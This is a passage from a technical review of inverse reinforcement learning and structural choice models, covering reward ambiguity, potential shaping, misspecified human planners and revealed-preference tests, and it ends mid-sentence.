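*h*(*s*) works like a deposit that the woman receives when she arrives in a state and hands back when she next acts. The timing gives both payments the same discount, so they cancel for every future state she visits. Only the deposit for her current state remains, and she hands that back whatever she does next. Each *Q*(*s*,*a*) therefore falls by *h*(*s*). Her behaviour does not change, because the soft-optimal formula depends only on differences in *Q* between actions in the same state.

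The room reward becomes the left-door reward if room X has a potential of ln 4 and everything else has a potential of 0. Going left then earns 0 + ln 4 − 0, which is ln 4. Going right earns 0. Being in X earns ln 4 + 0 − ln 4, which is 0. These are the entries in the second row. Using *V* as the potential gives the log-probability reward. *V* is ln 5 in the hall and ln 4 in room X, so going left earns ln 4 − ln 5, or ln 0.8.

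The equivalence fails after the swap because the formula depends on the transition probabilities *p*(*s*′ | *s*,*a*), which the swap changes. The left-door reward still gives the bonus for room X to anyone who goes left, because going left used to lead there. A correctly shaped reward would now give it for going right. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem for a self-driving car that learns its rewards from city traffic. If those rewards partly reflect how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city but fail in the country.

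Shaping also accounts for all of the ambiguity. Van der Laan and his colleagues explain that every reward function that implies the same soft-optimal policy, under the same transitions and discount factor, is a shaped version of the true one. These rewards are *observationally equivalent*, and behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. In a room of 100 squares with four possible directions on each, there are 400 rewards to find. The probabilities of choosing the four directions on each square must sum to one, so behaviour supplies only 300 independent values. More data makes the estimates of those values more precise but doesn't determine the remaining 100 numbers.

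### Picking one reward

To report a single reward function, an analyst has to add a restriction that doesn't come from the observed choices. Economists commonly assume that they know the value of one action in every state, the *anchor action*, and usually set it to zero. In the hall, this could mean giving 0 to going right and, since staying put is the only thing to do in either room, 0 to being in X or Y. The only number left to estimate is the value of going left, which comes out at ln 4. By choosing this anchor, the analyst has settled on the left-door reward, and if the woman in fact wants room X, the analyst will be wrong about what she does after the swap. The original data can't reveal the mistake, because behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, and that is the number the anchor sets.

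Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", and *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) uses a simulation to show how much error it can cause. A firm decides each period whether to be active in a market. Researchers see it enter and leave, but they seldom see what it pays to enter, its fixed costs while active, or its scrap value, which is what it recovers by closing down. They usually set one of the three to zero to get round this.

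If they wrongly set fixed costs to zero, the firm appears more profitable than it is. To explain why it doesn't enter more often and stay longer, the fitted model needs high entry costs and high scrap values. It still matches the firm's behaviour perfectly. But when the researchers simulate a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, the model exaggerates the effect, because with such inflated numbers it pays to enter, close down and enter again. Wrongly setting the scrap value to zero pushes the estimated entry cost down instead, sometimes below zero, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can then have the wrong sign. (Cut a cost of −10 by a fifth and it becomes −8, so the "subsidy" makes entry less attractive.)

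Sometimes an anchor is easier to defend. Rawat and Rust discuss a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang use quitting as the anchor. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, now or later, so zero is a reasonable value for quitting. That value could still be wrong if readers had much better things to do on some evenings than on others and the model left that out.

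Machine-learning researchers more often restrict the reward to a few named features, as in maximum-entropy IRL. In the hall example, the method returns the room reward if the only feature is "is in room X", and the left-door reward if the only feature is "went left". Including both features doesn't show which reward is right, because their counts were identical on every day the analyst observed. If both weights start at zero, the algorithm raises them equally in each round and stops with each at ln 2, as in the third row of the table. Its prediction of 50% after the swap comes entirely from the starting weights.

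A third option is to let rewards depend only on states, not on actions. This rules out the left-door reward and picks the room reward. Rawat and Rust report a 2018 proof by Fu, Luo and Levine that, if the true reward has this form and the transitions involve no chance, their method recovers it up to a constant. They also tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot. After they disabled two of its legs, the robot could use the recovered reward to learn a new way of crawling, whereas one trained by an imitation method without this restriction failed completely. The restriction is harder to accept for people, because fares, effort and a sticking door attach to what someone does as well as where they end up. If the woman avoids the right door because it sticks, a states-only reward will wrongly predict that she will choose whichever door leads to room X.

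Finally, nearly all of these methods treat the discount factor as known. Suppose a walker comes to a fork, with a prize ten steps along the left-hand path and nothing on the right, and can't turn back after choosing. She goes left 80% of the time, so the prize must be worth ln 4 to her at the fork. If her discount factor is 0.9, the prize itself is worth 3.98. An analyst who assumes 0.99 will estimate 1.53 and fit her choices just as well. If the prize were two steps from the fork instead, she would go left 96% of the time, but the analyst would predict 82%. Economists have shown that choices can reveal the discount factor, but only with further restrictions on the rewards.

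### Predictions that survive

The ambiguity matters less if the analyst only wants predictions that are the same under all the equivalent rewards. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues worked out when predictions have this property, and the hall can illustrate their main cases.

Suppose the hall has a third door, and the woman chooses left, right and third on 60%, 15% and 25% of days. If someone locks the third door, every equivalent reward predicts that she will go left 80% of the time. Equivalent rewards still give the same predictions after an action is removed, provided that the remaining actions lead where they did before. They also give the same predictions after a known amount is added to a reward. With the original two doors, a bonus of ln 2 for going right lowers the predicted share of left turns to 67% under every row of the table. But the researcher has to know the bonus in units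 of reward before fitting the model, and nobody knows in advance how many units a pound is worth to her.

Percentage changes are usually not safe. If the reward for being in either room doubles, the room reward predicts that she will go left 94% of the time, while the left-door reward still predicts 80% because it gives the rooms no value to double. This problem affects one of the founding studies in the field, Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines. Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and that a bus with a new engine costs nothing to run. He then predicted how often engines would be replaced if replacement became more expensive. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that, if the cost rises by a percentage, this prediction depends on his assumptions as well as the data.

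Predictions are also generally unreliable when the transitions change, as when the rooms are swapped. The right named features can help. For example, in a model where a firm's profits depend in a known way on market demand, all the equivalent versions predict the same response to more volatile demand, even though the firm's entry costs, fixed costs and scrap value remain undetermined.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested restrictions that Scott had used in a study of American landowners deciding whether to plant crops. Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. They added data on land resale prices and rejected those zeros. They treated the prices as a measure of the long-run value *V*, which requires further assumptions about the land market. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, so that prediction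 alone would have given no reason to doubt Scott's restrictions. But the models predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertiliser.

Van der Laan's group shows that the difference in total expected reward between any two policies is also the same under every equivalent reward, as long as the transitions and discount factor don't change. This is because shaping adds the same amount to the value of both policies. In the hall, always going left is worth ln 4 more than always going right in each row of the table. The log-probability reward is therefore good enough for measuring how much someone would lose by following a different policy or having fewer options, even though it doesn't describe anything they want.

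This helps forecasting but makes the structural claim harder to test. If a researcher locks the third door and the woman goes left 80% of the time, as predicted, the result supports the soft-optimal formula, which implies that her odds between the other two doors stay at 4 to 1. It doesn't favour the room reward over the left-door reward or the log-probability reward. To learn which reward is right, the researcher has to make a change for which the equivalent rewards predict different behaviour, and so needs to observe her in more than one environment.

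### Reporting the whole set

When no such observations are available, an analyst can report the range of predictions that the equivalent rewards allow. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They replace strong restrictions, such as "scrap value is zero", with mild ones, such as "entry costs are not negative" and "profits rise with demand". A computer then finds the lowest and highest predictions produced by rewards that satisfy these restrictions and fit the data.

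In the hall, with no restrictions, the predicted share of left turns after the swap can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Suppose the analyst assumes that the woman likes the left door at least as much as the right one, and room X at least as much as room Y. The ln 4 must then be divided between door and room with neither part negative, so the predicted share lies between 20% and 80%. That range is still wide, but it reflects what the data and the assumptions support.

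Das, Roberts and Tybout compared export subsidies and concluded that subsidising export revenue gives the best return and subsidising the cost of entering export markets the worst. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and their colleagues applied the method to this comparison and found that the ranking held under weaker assumptions than the original study's, but only if a firm's scrap value was the same in every state. Without that assumption, the entry subsidy could give the best return. Fitting a single model would have produced a ranking without revealing that it depended on this assumption.

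Machine-learning researchers call the rewards that fit the observed behaviour the *feasible set*. They usually need a machine to act, and a set of possible rewards is not enough to determine what it should do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing solutions into three kinds. Some methods pick any reward in the set, without knowing whether it is the right one. Others choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across the set, which can make the machine too cautious. The rest choose the policy that performs best on average across the set.

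Lazzati and Metelli average the candidate reward functions. For a fixed policy, doubling the rewards doubles the total, and adding two reward functions adds their totals. The policy that does best on average is therefore also the best policy for the average reward, which they call the *centroid* and derive a formula for. The average depends on how much weight each reward function gets, and equal weights can favour some policies over others. Suppose the left door leads to a room with ten things to do and the right door to a room with one. If every reward is drawn at random from the same range, the best of the ten will usually beat the one, so the analyst would be assuming before seeing any data that most people prefer the left door. Lazzati and Metelli choose weights that avoid this bias.

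A centroid is a sensible compromise for a machine that must act without knowing which reward is right, but it describes a person poorly. If every division of the ln 4 between door and room gets equal weight, the centroid assigns ln 2 to each and predicts a 50% chance of going left after the swap. A woman who wants room X would go left 20% of the time and one who dislikes the sticking door 80%, so the prediction would be wrong for both.

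Analysts can also shrink the set of possible rewards by adding people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, the analyst sets a limit on how far that person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible total reward, then keeps only the rewards consistent with every limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and is certain to shrink it if that person does enough that nobody else did and their limit is small enough. However, a reward that gives the same number to every action in every state always remains, because it makes all behaviour equally good, so researchers need additional criteria to avoid choosing it. The method also assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward. That is reasonable for operators teaching a robot the same task, but researchers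 studying how people decide are usually trying to find out, among other things, whether two people want the same thing.

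## What happens when people do not plan as the algorithm assumes?

More than one reward function can explain a person's behavior even when the analyst models their planning correctly. If the planning model is wrong, the algorithm also treats the person's planning errors as evidence of what they want.

Suppose a woman stands where two corridors begin. An object worth 6 to her lies one step down the left corridor, and an object worth 10 lies five steps down the right one. She can't turn back, so she can get only one. She chooses by the soft-optimal formula with σ = 1 and doesn't discount later rewards, but she looks only two steps ahead. As far as she can tell, the right corridor is worth 0, so she goes left 99.8% of the time.

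An analyst who assumes that she looks all the way down both corridors will conclude that she prefers the near object. She chooses it at odds of about 400 to 1, which under this assumption implies a gap of 6 between the two rewards, so if the near object is worth 6, the analyst will infer that the far one is worth 0. An analyst who assumes that she looks only two steps ahead will conclude that the near object is worth 6 more than an empty corridor, but will learn nothing about the far object, which could be worth 10, 1,000 or −1,000.

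Both models fit her choices perfectly, and watching her for longer won't distinguish them, but moving the far object to two steps away will. She then takes it 98% of the time, while the first analyst still expects her to go left. A test of the structural claim would therefore catch this mistake, but some other mistakes about the planner won't show up however the environment is changed.

### One policy, many pairs

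Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an analyst could learn without assuming anything about the planner. They assume the analyst knows the person's whole policy, even what she would do in situations that never arise. A planner and a reward function form a *compatible pair* if the planner, given that reward function, produces her policy.

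For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy proves this. The table shows how this works in the corridors.

| Planner | Near object | Far object | Goes left, far object five steps away | Goes left, far object two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks two steps ahead, seeks reward | 6 | 10 | 99.8% | 1.8% |
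| Looks all the way, seeks reward | 6 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Looks two steps ahead, avoids reward | −6 | −10 | 99.8% | 1.8% |
| Ignores reward, follows her policy | anything | anything | 99.8% | 1.8% |

Moving the far object rules out the second row. The other three rows give the same behavior in every environment, because someone who seeks a reward behaves exactly like someone who plans the same way but avoids the opposite reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a perfectly rational version of her. This version gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, so even her mistakes count as what she wanted.

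None of this matters for forecasting. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, compares the situation to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever favour one over the other, and either can be used for prediction. The predictive and structural claims therefore still hold. It does matter when someone wants to help her, because a machine that acts on the third row will keep both objects away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

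### Does simplicity pick the right pair?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in four steps against the obvious objection that it is needlessly strange to suppose a woman carefully avoids what she values, and that analysts should prefer simpler hypotheses. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question.

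1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A few extra lines of program turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs, such as the planner that ignores rewards or the woman who wants whatever she does. So these pairs are close to the simplest possible.
3. Two minus signs turn any sensible pair into its opposite, so the opposite is about as simple.
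4. The sensible pair is a good deal more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify when people make mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

The first three steps hold in any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which basic operations, such as picking the action with the highest reward, take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-letter name, but they would need to know the true pair already.

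However, hypotheses that are "about as simple" can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely. If the sensible pair happened to be the simplest, the prior could strongly favour it over the degenerate pairs in step 2. Whether it is the simplest depends on step 4, for which Armstrong and Mindermann offer qualitative arguments and a conjecture. They point out, for example, that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers change what they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include such details, but so would her policy, since it specifies how she behaves in each case. If her brain runs a planner on something like a reward, the shortest program for her policy might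 do the same, and labelling the planner and the reward would then add little to its length.

Step 3 is harder to reject. A program that chooses the lowest number need not be longer than one that chooses the highest, so simplicity gives hardly any reason to conclude that the woman seeks rewards rather than avoids their opposites.

### Adding assumptions or measuring the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. One such assumption is that people mostly act to get what they want. It may seem too obvious to state, but it rules out the third row of the table, which the data alone can't do.

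More detailed assumptions can describe particular errors. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a general scheme in which the analyst fixes some parts of the planner and estimates others, such as how optimistic a person's beliefs are. The corridor analyst could fix the soft-optimal formula and estimate the woman's foresight by placing objects at several distances, much as the road-task study by Kim, Jeong and colleagues lets foresight vary. The estimate depends on the fixed parts being right. If she looks to the end of the corridor but discounts later rewards steeply, an analyst whose model includes limited foresight but no discounting will mistake her impatience for limited foresight.

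The analyst can also calibrate the planner on a task where the reward is known, such as a choice between £6 in the left corridor and £10 in the right, assuming that she prefers more money. If she leaves the £10 when it is five steps away but takes it when it is two steps away, she plans only a few steps ahead. The analyst can then use a planner with the same short foresight to infer how much she values other objects. This works only if she looks equally far ahead in both tasks, and cash may make her look further ahead.

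Learning a planner from data has proved difficult so far. In 2019, Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical problems, according to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report in *Human irrationality* that the gain over simply assuming soft-optimal choice was very limited. Shah's team attributed this to their learned planner being more brittle than exact planning, so the result reflects the limits of the available tools more than a problem with the idea.

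A third reply is to examine the procedure as well as the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens, and he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but the procedures also differ, because Alice judges Bob's hand from the cards in the first case and from his manner in the second. Anyone who could read her procedure could tell which she was using, provided they knew what its parts stood for. Working out what the parts stand for in a human brain is a hard problem of its own.

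### How much a wrong planner costs

Analysts will never have a perfect model of how people plan, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first considers the worst case. When actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, for any set of observations there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but the squared distance between their true reward and the inferred one is more than half the maximum possible.

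Suppose someone can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1. She likes low settings but sometimes, oddly, stops at exactly 1. This habit affects such a narrow range that her overall behaviour barely departs from the model. But if the analyst sees only one setting and it is 1, the analyst will infer that she likes high settings. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the odd behaviour has to affect exactly the actions that the analyst happens to see.

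They then give conditions under which the error stays bounded:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi\right)\right]$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the recovered weights and the true ones. On the right side, *D*~KL~ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed choice probabilities \(\tilde\pi\) are from the person's real ones \(\pi^*\), averaged over the situations she encounters. A better model of her behaviour therefore gives a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

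The number *c* comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a grid of nine squares, where going up is best when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also assume that only one reward function fits best, which sets aside the problem of observationally equivalent rewards.

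Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be weak. For someone more short-sighted than the analyst assumes, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions and *R*~max~ the largest possible reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.9, this limit is 1,600. Unless *c* is very large, that guarantees nothing useful about a reward known to lie between 1 and 4.

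The experiments are more reassuring than the theorem. In three grid worlds, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the chance of slipping, and the error in the recovered reward grew gradually as behaviour moved away from the model. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The unknown reward was a single number, the pad's position, and its estimate improved without sudden jumps as the assumed planner became more like the human players.

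This is weaker evidence about people than it may appear. The researchers used behavioural cloning on the ten players' pooled games to train a single imitation player, which stood in for the true human policy. They then improved the assumed planner by mixing in more and more of that same imitation player. An analyst who has to improve the planner without access to the true policy may not see such steady progress.

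### Why the formal results disagree

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches much gloomier conclusions. Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of weights. Doubling every reward moves the weights a long way without changing what anyone should do, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite choices. They instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank every policy in the same order and never exceeds 1. If the analyst is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transitions, standard IRL can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

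Potential-based shaping explains why. It adds reward when the agent enters a square and subtracts reward when it leaves, and the two cancel only at the right discount factor. Suppose the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.91, but the true one is 0.90. If an empty square has a potential of 1,000, entering it adds 910 and leaving it a step later subtracts 1,000. Discounted by 0.91, that 1,000 is worth 910, so the analyst sees no net effect. At the true discount factor it is worth only 900, so the empty square appears to be worth 10, as much as the far object in the corridor. The potential can be set to any size, so the error can also be any size.

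An analyst who allows rewards only for a few named things cannot put a deposit on an empty square. For the walker at the fork, whose prize ten steps away was worth 3.98 at a discount factor of 0.90, an analyst who assumes 0.91 will estimate 3.56. That error is about a tenth, far short of a reversal. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the allowed rewards must then include the true one. Most of their disagreement with Hong and colleagues arises because Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity about the reward, while Skalse and Abate keep all of it.

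Assuming the wrong value of σ, the parameter for how randomly people choose, is harmless by Skalse and Abate's measure. It only rescales the fitted rewards, so they still rank every policy correctly. But the mistakes that psychologists have documented mostly concern patience, beliefs and attention, which this result does not cover.

### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Chan and colleagues tested a wider range of mistakes by altering one part of the planner at a time. Their simulated people could, for example, be short-sighted, optimistic, averse to losses or overconfident about controlling chance events. They used simulation because asking real people for their true rewards would add assumptions about how people report them.

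Wrongly treating these simulated people as soft-optimal was sometimes worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. In one example, which resembles the corridors, a short-sighted walker in a grid heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond her planning horizon, and the standard method infers that the two are worth nearly the same. Assuming the right kind of error but the wrong severity often gave much better results than assuming soft-optimal choice, and so did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another.

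Surprisingly, mistakes can make rewards easier to infer, if the analyst knows what the mistakes are. In the corridors, a far-sighted woman takes the object worth 10 whether the near one is worth 6 or nothing, so her choice doesn't show which it is. A woman who looks only two steps ahead goes left if the near object is worth 6 but has no reason to prefer left if it is worth nothing, so her choice gives evidence about its value.

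Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated motorway merge with four candidate reward functions. With a planning horizon of seven steps, the driver behaved similarly under all four, and the analyst's average uncertainty afterwards was 1.383, almost the same as guessing among the four (ln 4, or 1.386). With a horizon of three steps, a driver who cared enough about speed would leave the road to overtake, and the uncertainty fell to 0.690, about the same as guessing between two. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that the planner can't be inferred from behaviour alone, because Chan and colleagues gave the analyst the correct planner.

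### Limited attention and imperfect demonstrators

Recent methods try to estimate the planner's faults or to rely less on the planner. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models drivers who plan using only the objects they attend to. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different mixtures of three attentional biases, recorded 125 trips by each, and estimated all three biases together. Some were harder to recover than others, including a bias toward ignoring parked cars, which could have serious consequences. Drivers in this model also attend to whatever matters most for their plan, and this outweighs the bias, so the bias has little effect on how they drive. This parameter-recovery check shows only which biases an analyst could hope to detect in people who plan this way.

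The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* needs only a limit on how far each person falls short of optimal behavior, not a detailed model of how they plan. Kim and colleagues point out that maximum-likelihood methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it is a common mistake. They also prove that maximum-entropy IRL, even with a separate noise level for each demonstrator, can remain wrong by a fixed amount on data from which their own method recovers the right set of rewards almost exactly.

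In the corridors, the woman loses about 4 by going left. If the analyst allows for a loss of up to 4 and knows that the near object is worth 6, the far one can be worth up to about 10, and its true value is just inside that limit. If the analyst allows for a loss of only 2, the limit falls to about 8 and excludes the true value. The analyst no longer has to say why she errs, but still has to assume how much she could lose by erring, and her choices alone don't reveal that either.

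### Mistaken beliefs

Someone can plan well and still go wrong because they are mistaken about the world. The woman might look all the way down the right-hand corridor and wrongly believe that the far object has gone. According to Rawat and Rust, both the economic and the machine-learning traditions assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. The analyst must then either assume those beliefs are correct or treat them as another unknown.

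The Lunar Lander players kept crashing short of the pad. An analyst who assumed that they understood the game's gravity could wrongly conclude that they were aiming for that spot. Hong and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Reddy and colleagues that recovered people's rewards more accurately by also estimating their beliefs about how the world responds to their actions.

If the reward is known, an analyst can use people's choices to estimate their beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues did this in 2025 with professional tennis servers, who presumably want to win. If a player would win more points by serving wide more often but keeps serving down the middle, the choice suggests a mistaken belief about which serve works, and match records can show how large the mistake is. Sport is unusual because hardly anyone disputes the goal and the result of each choice is recorded. The estimated beliefs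 still depend on how the analyst assumes players plan, because a player who knows the right mixture of serves but can't stick to it under pressure will look misinformed.

### People who are still learning

Beliefs and planning also change with practice. In one simulation, Hong and colleagues stopped training their lunar-lander pilots at different stages, and the error in the recovered reward again grew gradually as the pilots became less skilled. But each pilot's skill stayed fixed throughout the data, whereas real learners improve while the analyst is recording them.

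Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2024), in *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making*, recorded people learning the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Participants solved a four-disk puzzle ten times and then a five-disk puzzle five times. During the four-disk puzzles, different groups received different kinds of feedback from a program that could identify the best moves. The researchers treated the players as noisily optimal and used maximum-entropy IRL to study how feedback affected the "implicit human reward structure" behind their moves.

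Every player had a target arrangement to reach, so the main goal was known from the start. Their skill presumably changed. Suppose a player makes the right move at some junction half the time in the first five puzzles and 90% of the time in the last five. If the two possible moves differ only in their fitted reward, the difference between them is 0 in the early puzzles and 2.2 in the later ones. Pooling all ten puzzles gives a difference of 0.85, which describes the player at neither stage. Someone who took these numbers as measures of what the player wanted would conclude that the player came to care about solving the puzzle, when the player may have cared just as much at the beginning and not known how to solve it.

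Gupta and colleagues conclude that people treat feedback as a sign of long-term success, not just as an immediate reward. They compared models in which feedback changes the long-run value *Q*, changes the immediate reward, or has no direct effect. They acknowledge that the model in which feedback changes *Q* is equivalent to one in which feedback influences the player's next move without changing their valuation. The players' choices therefore support this alternative as well as they support the conclusion.

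An analyst could also use the same data for the opposite analysis, fixing the reward at reaching the target and estimating how many moves ahead each player looks in each puzzle. If the estimates rose over the ten four-disk puzzles, the analyst could use each player's last estimate to predict their moves in the five-disk puzzles, where players received no feedback.

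## Can the assumption that people maximise a reward be refuted?

All the methods described so far assume that a person has a reward function and then try to find it. Economists can check that assumption first by looking for combinations of choices that no stable reward function could explain. Paul Samuelson began this approach, called *revealed preference*, in 1938. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to IRL.

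### Two shopping trips

A woman spends her full budget of £10 on apples and pears on each of two shopping trips. On the first trip, apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On the second, apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. But each basket would have cost only £8 on the other trip.

Suppose more fruit is always better and she always buys the basket with the highest *utility*, the economists' word for reward in a single choice. On the first trip she could have bought the second basket and had £2 left for another pear. She didn't, so the first basket must be worth more to her. By the same reasoning, her second trip implies that the second basket is worth more. No utility function fits both choices, and the analyst can conclude this without estimating anything.

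Without the assumption that more is better, a utility function that gave every basket the same value would fit any purchases.

A defender of the utility account could reply that her tastes changed between the trips, or that she takes a high price as a sign of good fruit. Either could be true, but a utility function that can change from trip to trip, or depend on prices in any way, fits any purchases. The two trips refute a stable utility function for fruit, and a defender can keep the general idea only by making it untestable on these data.

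### Afriat's theorem

With more than two trips, her choices can contradict each other in a longer cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out all such cycles. If a chain of choices shows that A is at least as good as Z, she must never buy Z when A is cheaper.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function in which more is better explains all of them. An analyst can check this by looking for two numbers for each trip *k*, a utility *u*~k~ and a positive number λ~k~, such that for every pair of trips

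$$u_s \le u_k + \lambda_k\, p_k\cdot(x_s - x_k)$$

Here *p*~k~ contains the prices on trip *k*, *x*~k~ is the basket she bought, and λ~k~ is what an extra pound was worth to her. The inequality limits how much better basket *s* can be than basket *k*, given how much more *s* would have cost at the prices on trip *k*.

For the two trips, the inequalities are *u*~2~ ≤ *u*~1~ − 2λ~1~ and *u*~1~ ≤ *u*~2~ − 2λ~2~. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ~1~ + λ~2~), which is impossible because both λs are positive. For longer lists, a computer can search for a solution by linear programming.

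When a solution exists, we can use the numbers to build a utility function that fits, though many others usually fit too. Afriat's theorem also implies that if any such utility function fits, so does one with diminishing returns. So no finite list of purchases made on budgets like these could show that her utility lacks diminishing returns.

### From baskets to sequences of choices

A reward function for sequential choice is harder to refute, because a reward equal to the log-probability of each action fits any soft-optimal policy in a single environment. The assumption that people maximise a reward can be refuted only if the analyst observes more independent facts about behaviour than the model has free parameters.

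Rawat and Rust count |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) free values in a policy with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions in each, which gives 300 for the earlier room of 100 squares. An analyst who explains the policy with three feature weights therefore has 297 more values to match than weights to adjust. Econometricians call this surplus *overidentifying restrictions*. If the weights can't fit the policy, though, the analyst may have chosen the wrong features, and a different reward function might still fit.

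The analyst can test the reward account without choosing features by observing the same person in a second environment with the same rewards but different transitions. Together, the two policies have 600 free values. The 400 unrestricted rewards amount to only 399 free parameters, because adding a constant to all of them changes neither policy. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments determine all the rewards up to that constant if their transitions differ enough. In that case, there are 600 − 399 = 201 overidentifying restrictions.

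A second environment isn't always enough to refute the assumption. In the example of the hall with two doors, let *d* be how much more the woman likes going through the left door than the right, and *r* how much more she likes being in X than in Y. Her log-odds of going left are *d* + *r* before the rooms are swapped and *d* − *r* after. For any two percentages the analyst observes, other than 0 or 100, some *d* and *r* fit both, so the swap can't refute the idea that she has a reward function.

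A third arrangement, in which both doors lead to X, can refute the assumption. Only *d* matters there, and the first two arrangements have already determined it.

| Where the doors lead | Log-odds of going left | Goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Left to X, right to Y | *d* + *r* | 80%, observed |
| Left to Y, right to X | *d* − *r* | 50%, observed |
| Both to X | *d* | 67%, predicted |

Suppose the analyst watches her for 100 days under each arrangement, and she goes left on 90 of the last 100. The analyst can then test the restriction.

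1. Fit a separate percentage to each arrangement, which takes three numbers.
2. Fit *d* and *r* to all 300 days by maximum likelihood, which takes two.
3. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

If she is soft-optimal with fixed rewards, the result will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here it is about 20, so the analyst should reject the account. If she had gone left on 75 of the last 100 days, the result would have been 2.1, which could easily occur by chance.

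A rejection is evidence against the combination of fixed rewards, soft-optimal choice and correct beliefs, so it doesn't show which of them is wrong. For example, a participant may have held a false belief because she didn't notice that the rooms had moved. An experimenter can check for this by asking her where each door leads before she chooses.

### When people gather evidence first

People often gather evidence before they choose, and the analyst can't see it. A doctor, for example, orders tests one at a time, each with a cost, then either treats the patient or sends them home. If she sends an infected patient home, she may think such a mistake is minor, or another test may have cost too much.

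Krishnamurthy's method requires the analyst to observe a doctor in at least two environments. The tests, their costs and the share of patients who are infected stay the same, but the payoffs from right and wrong decisions differ. In each environment the analyst knows which patients were infected and how often the doctor treated infected and healthy ones, but doesn't need to know how many tests she ordered, how accurate they were or what they showed.

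The analyst then looks for payoffs *r*~m~(*x*,*a*) and evidence costs *z*~m~ for each environment *m* that satisfy two sets of inequalities:

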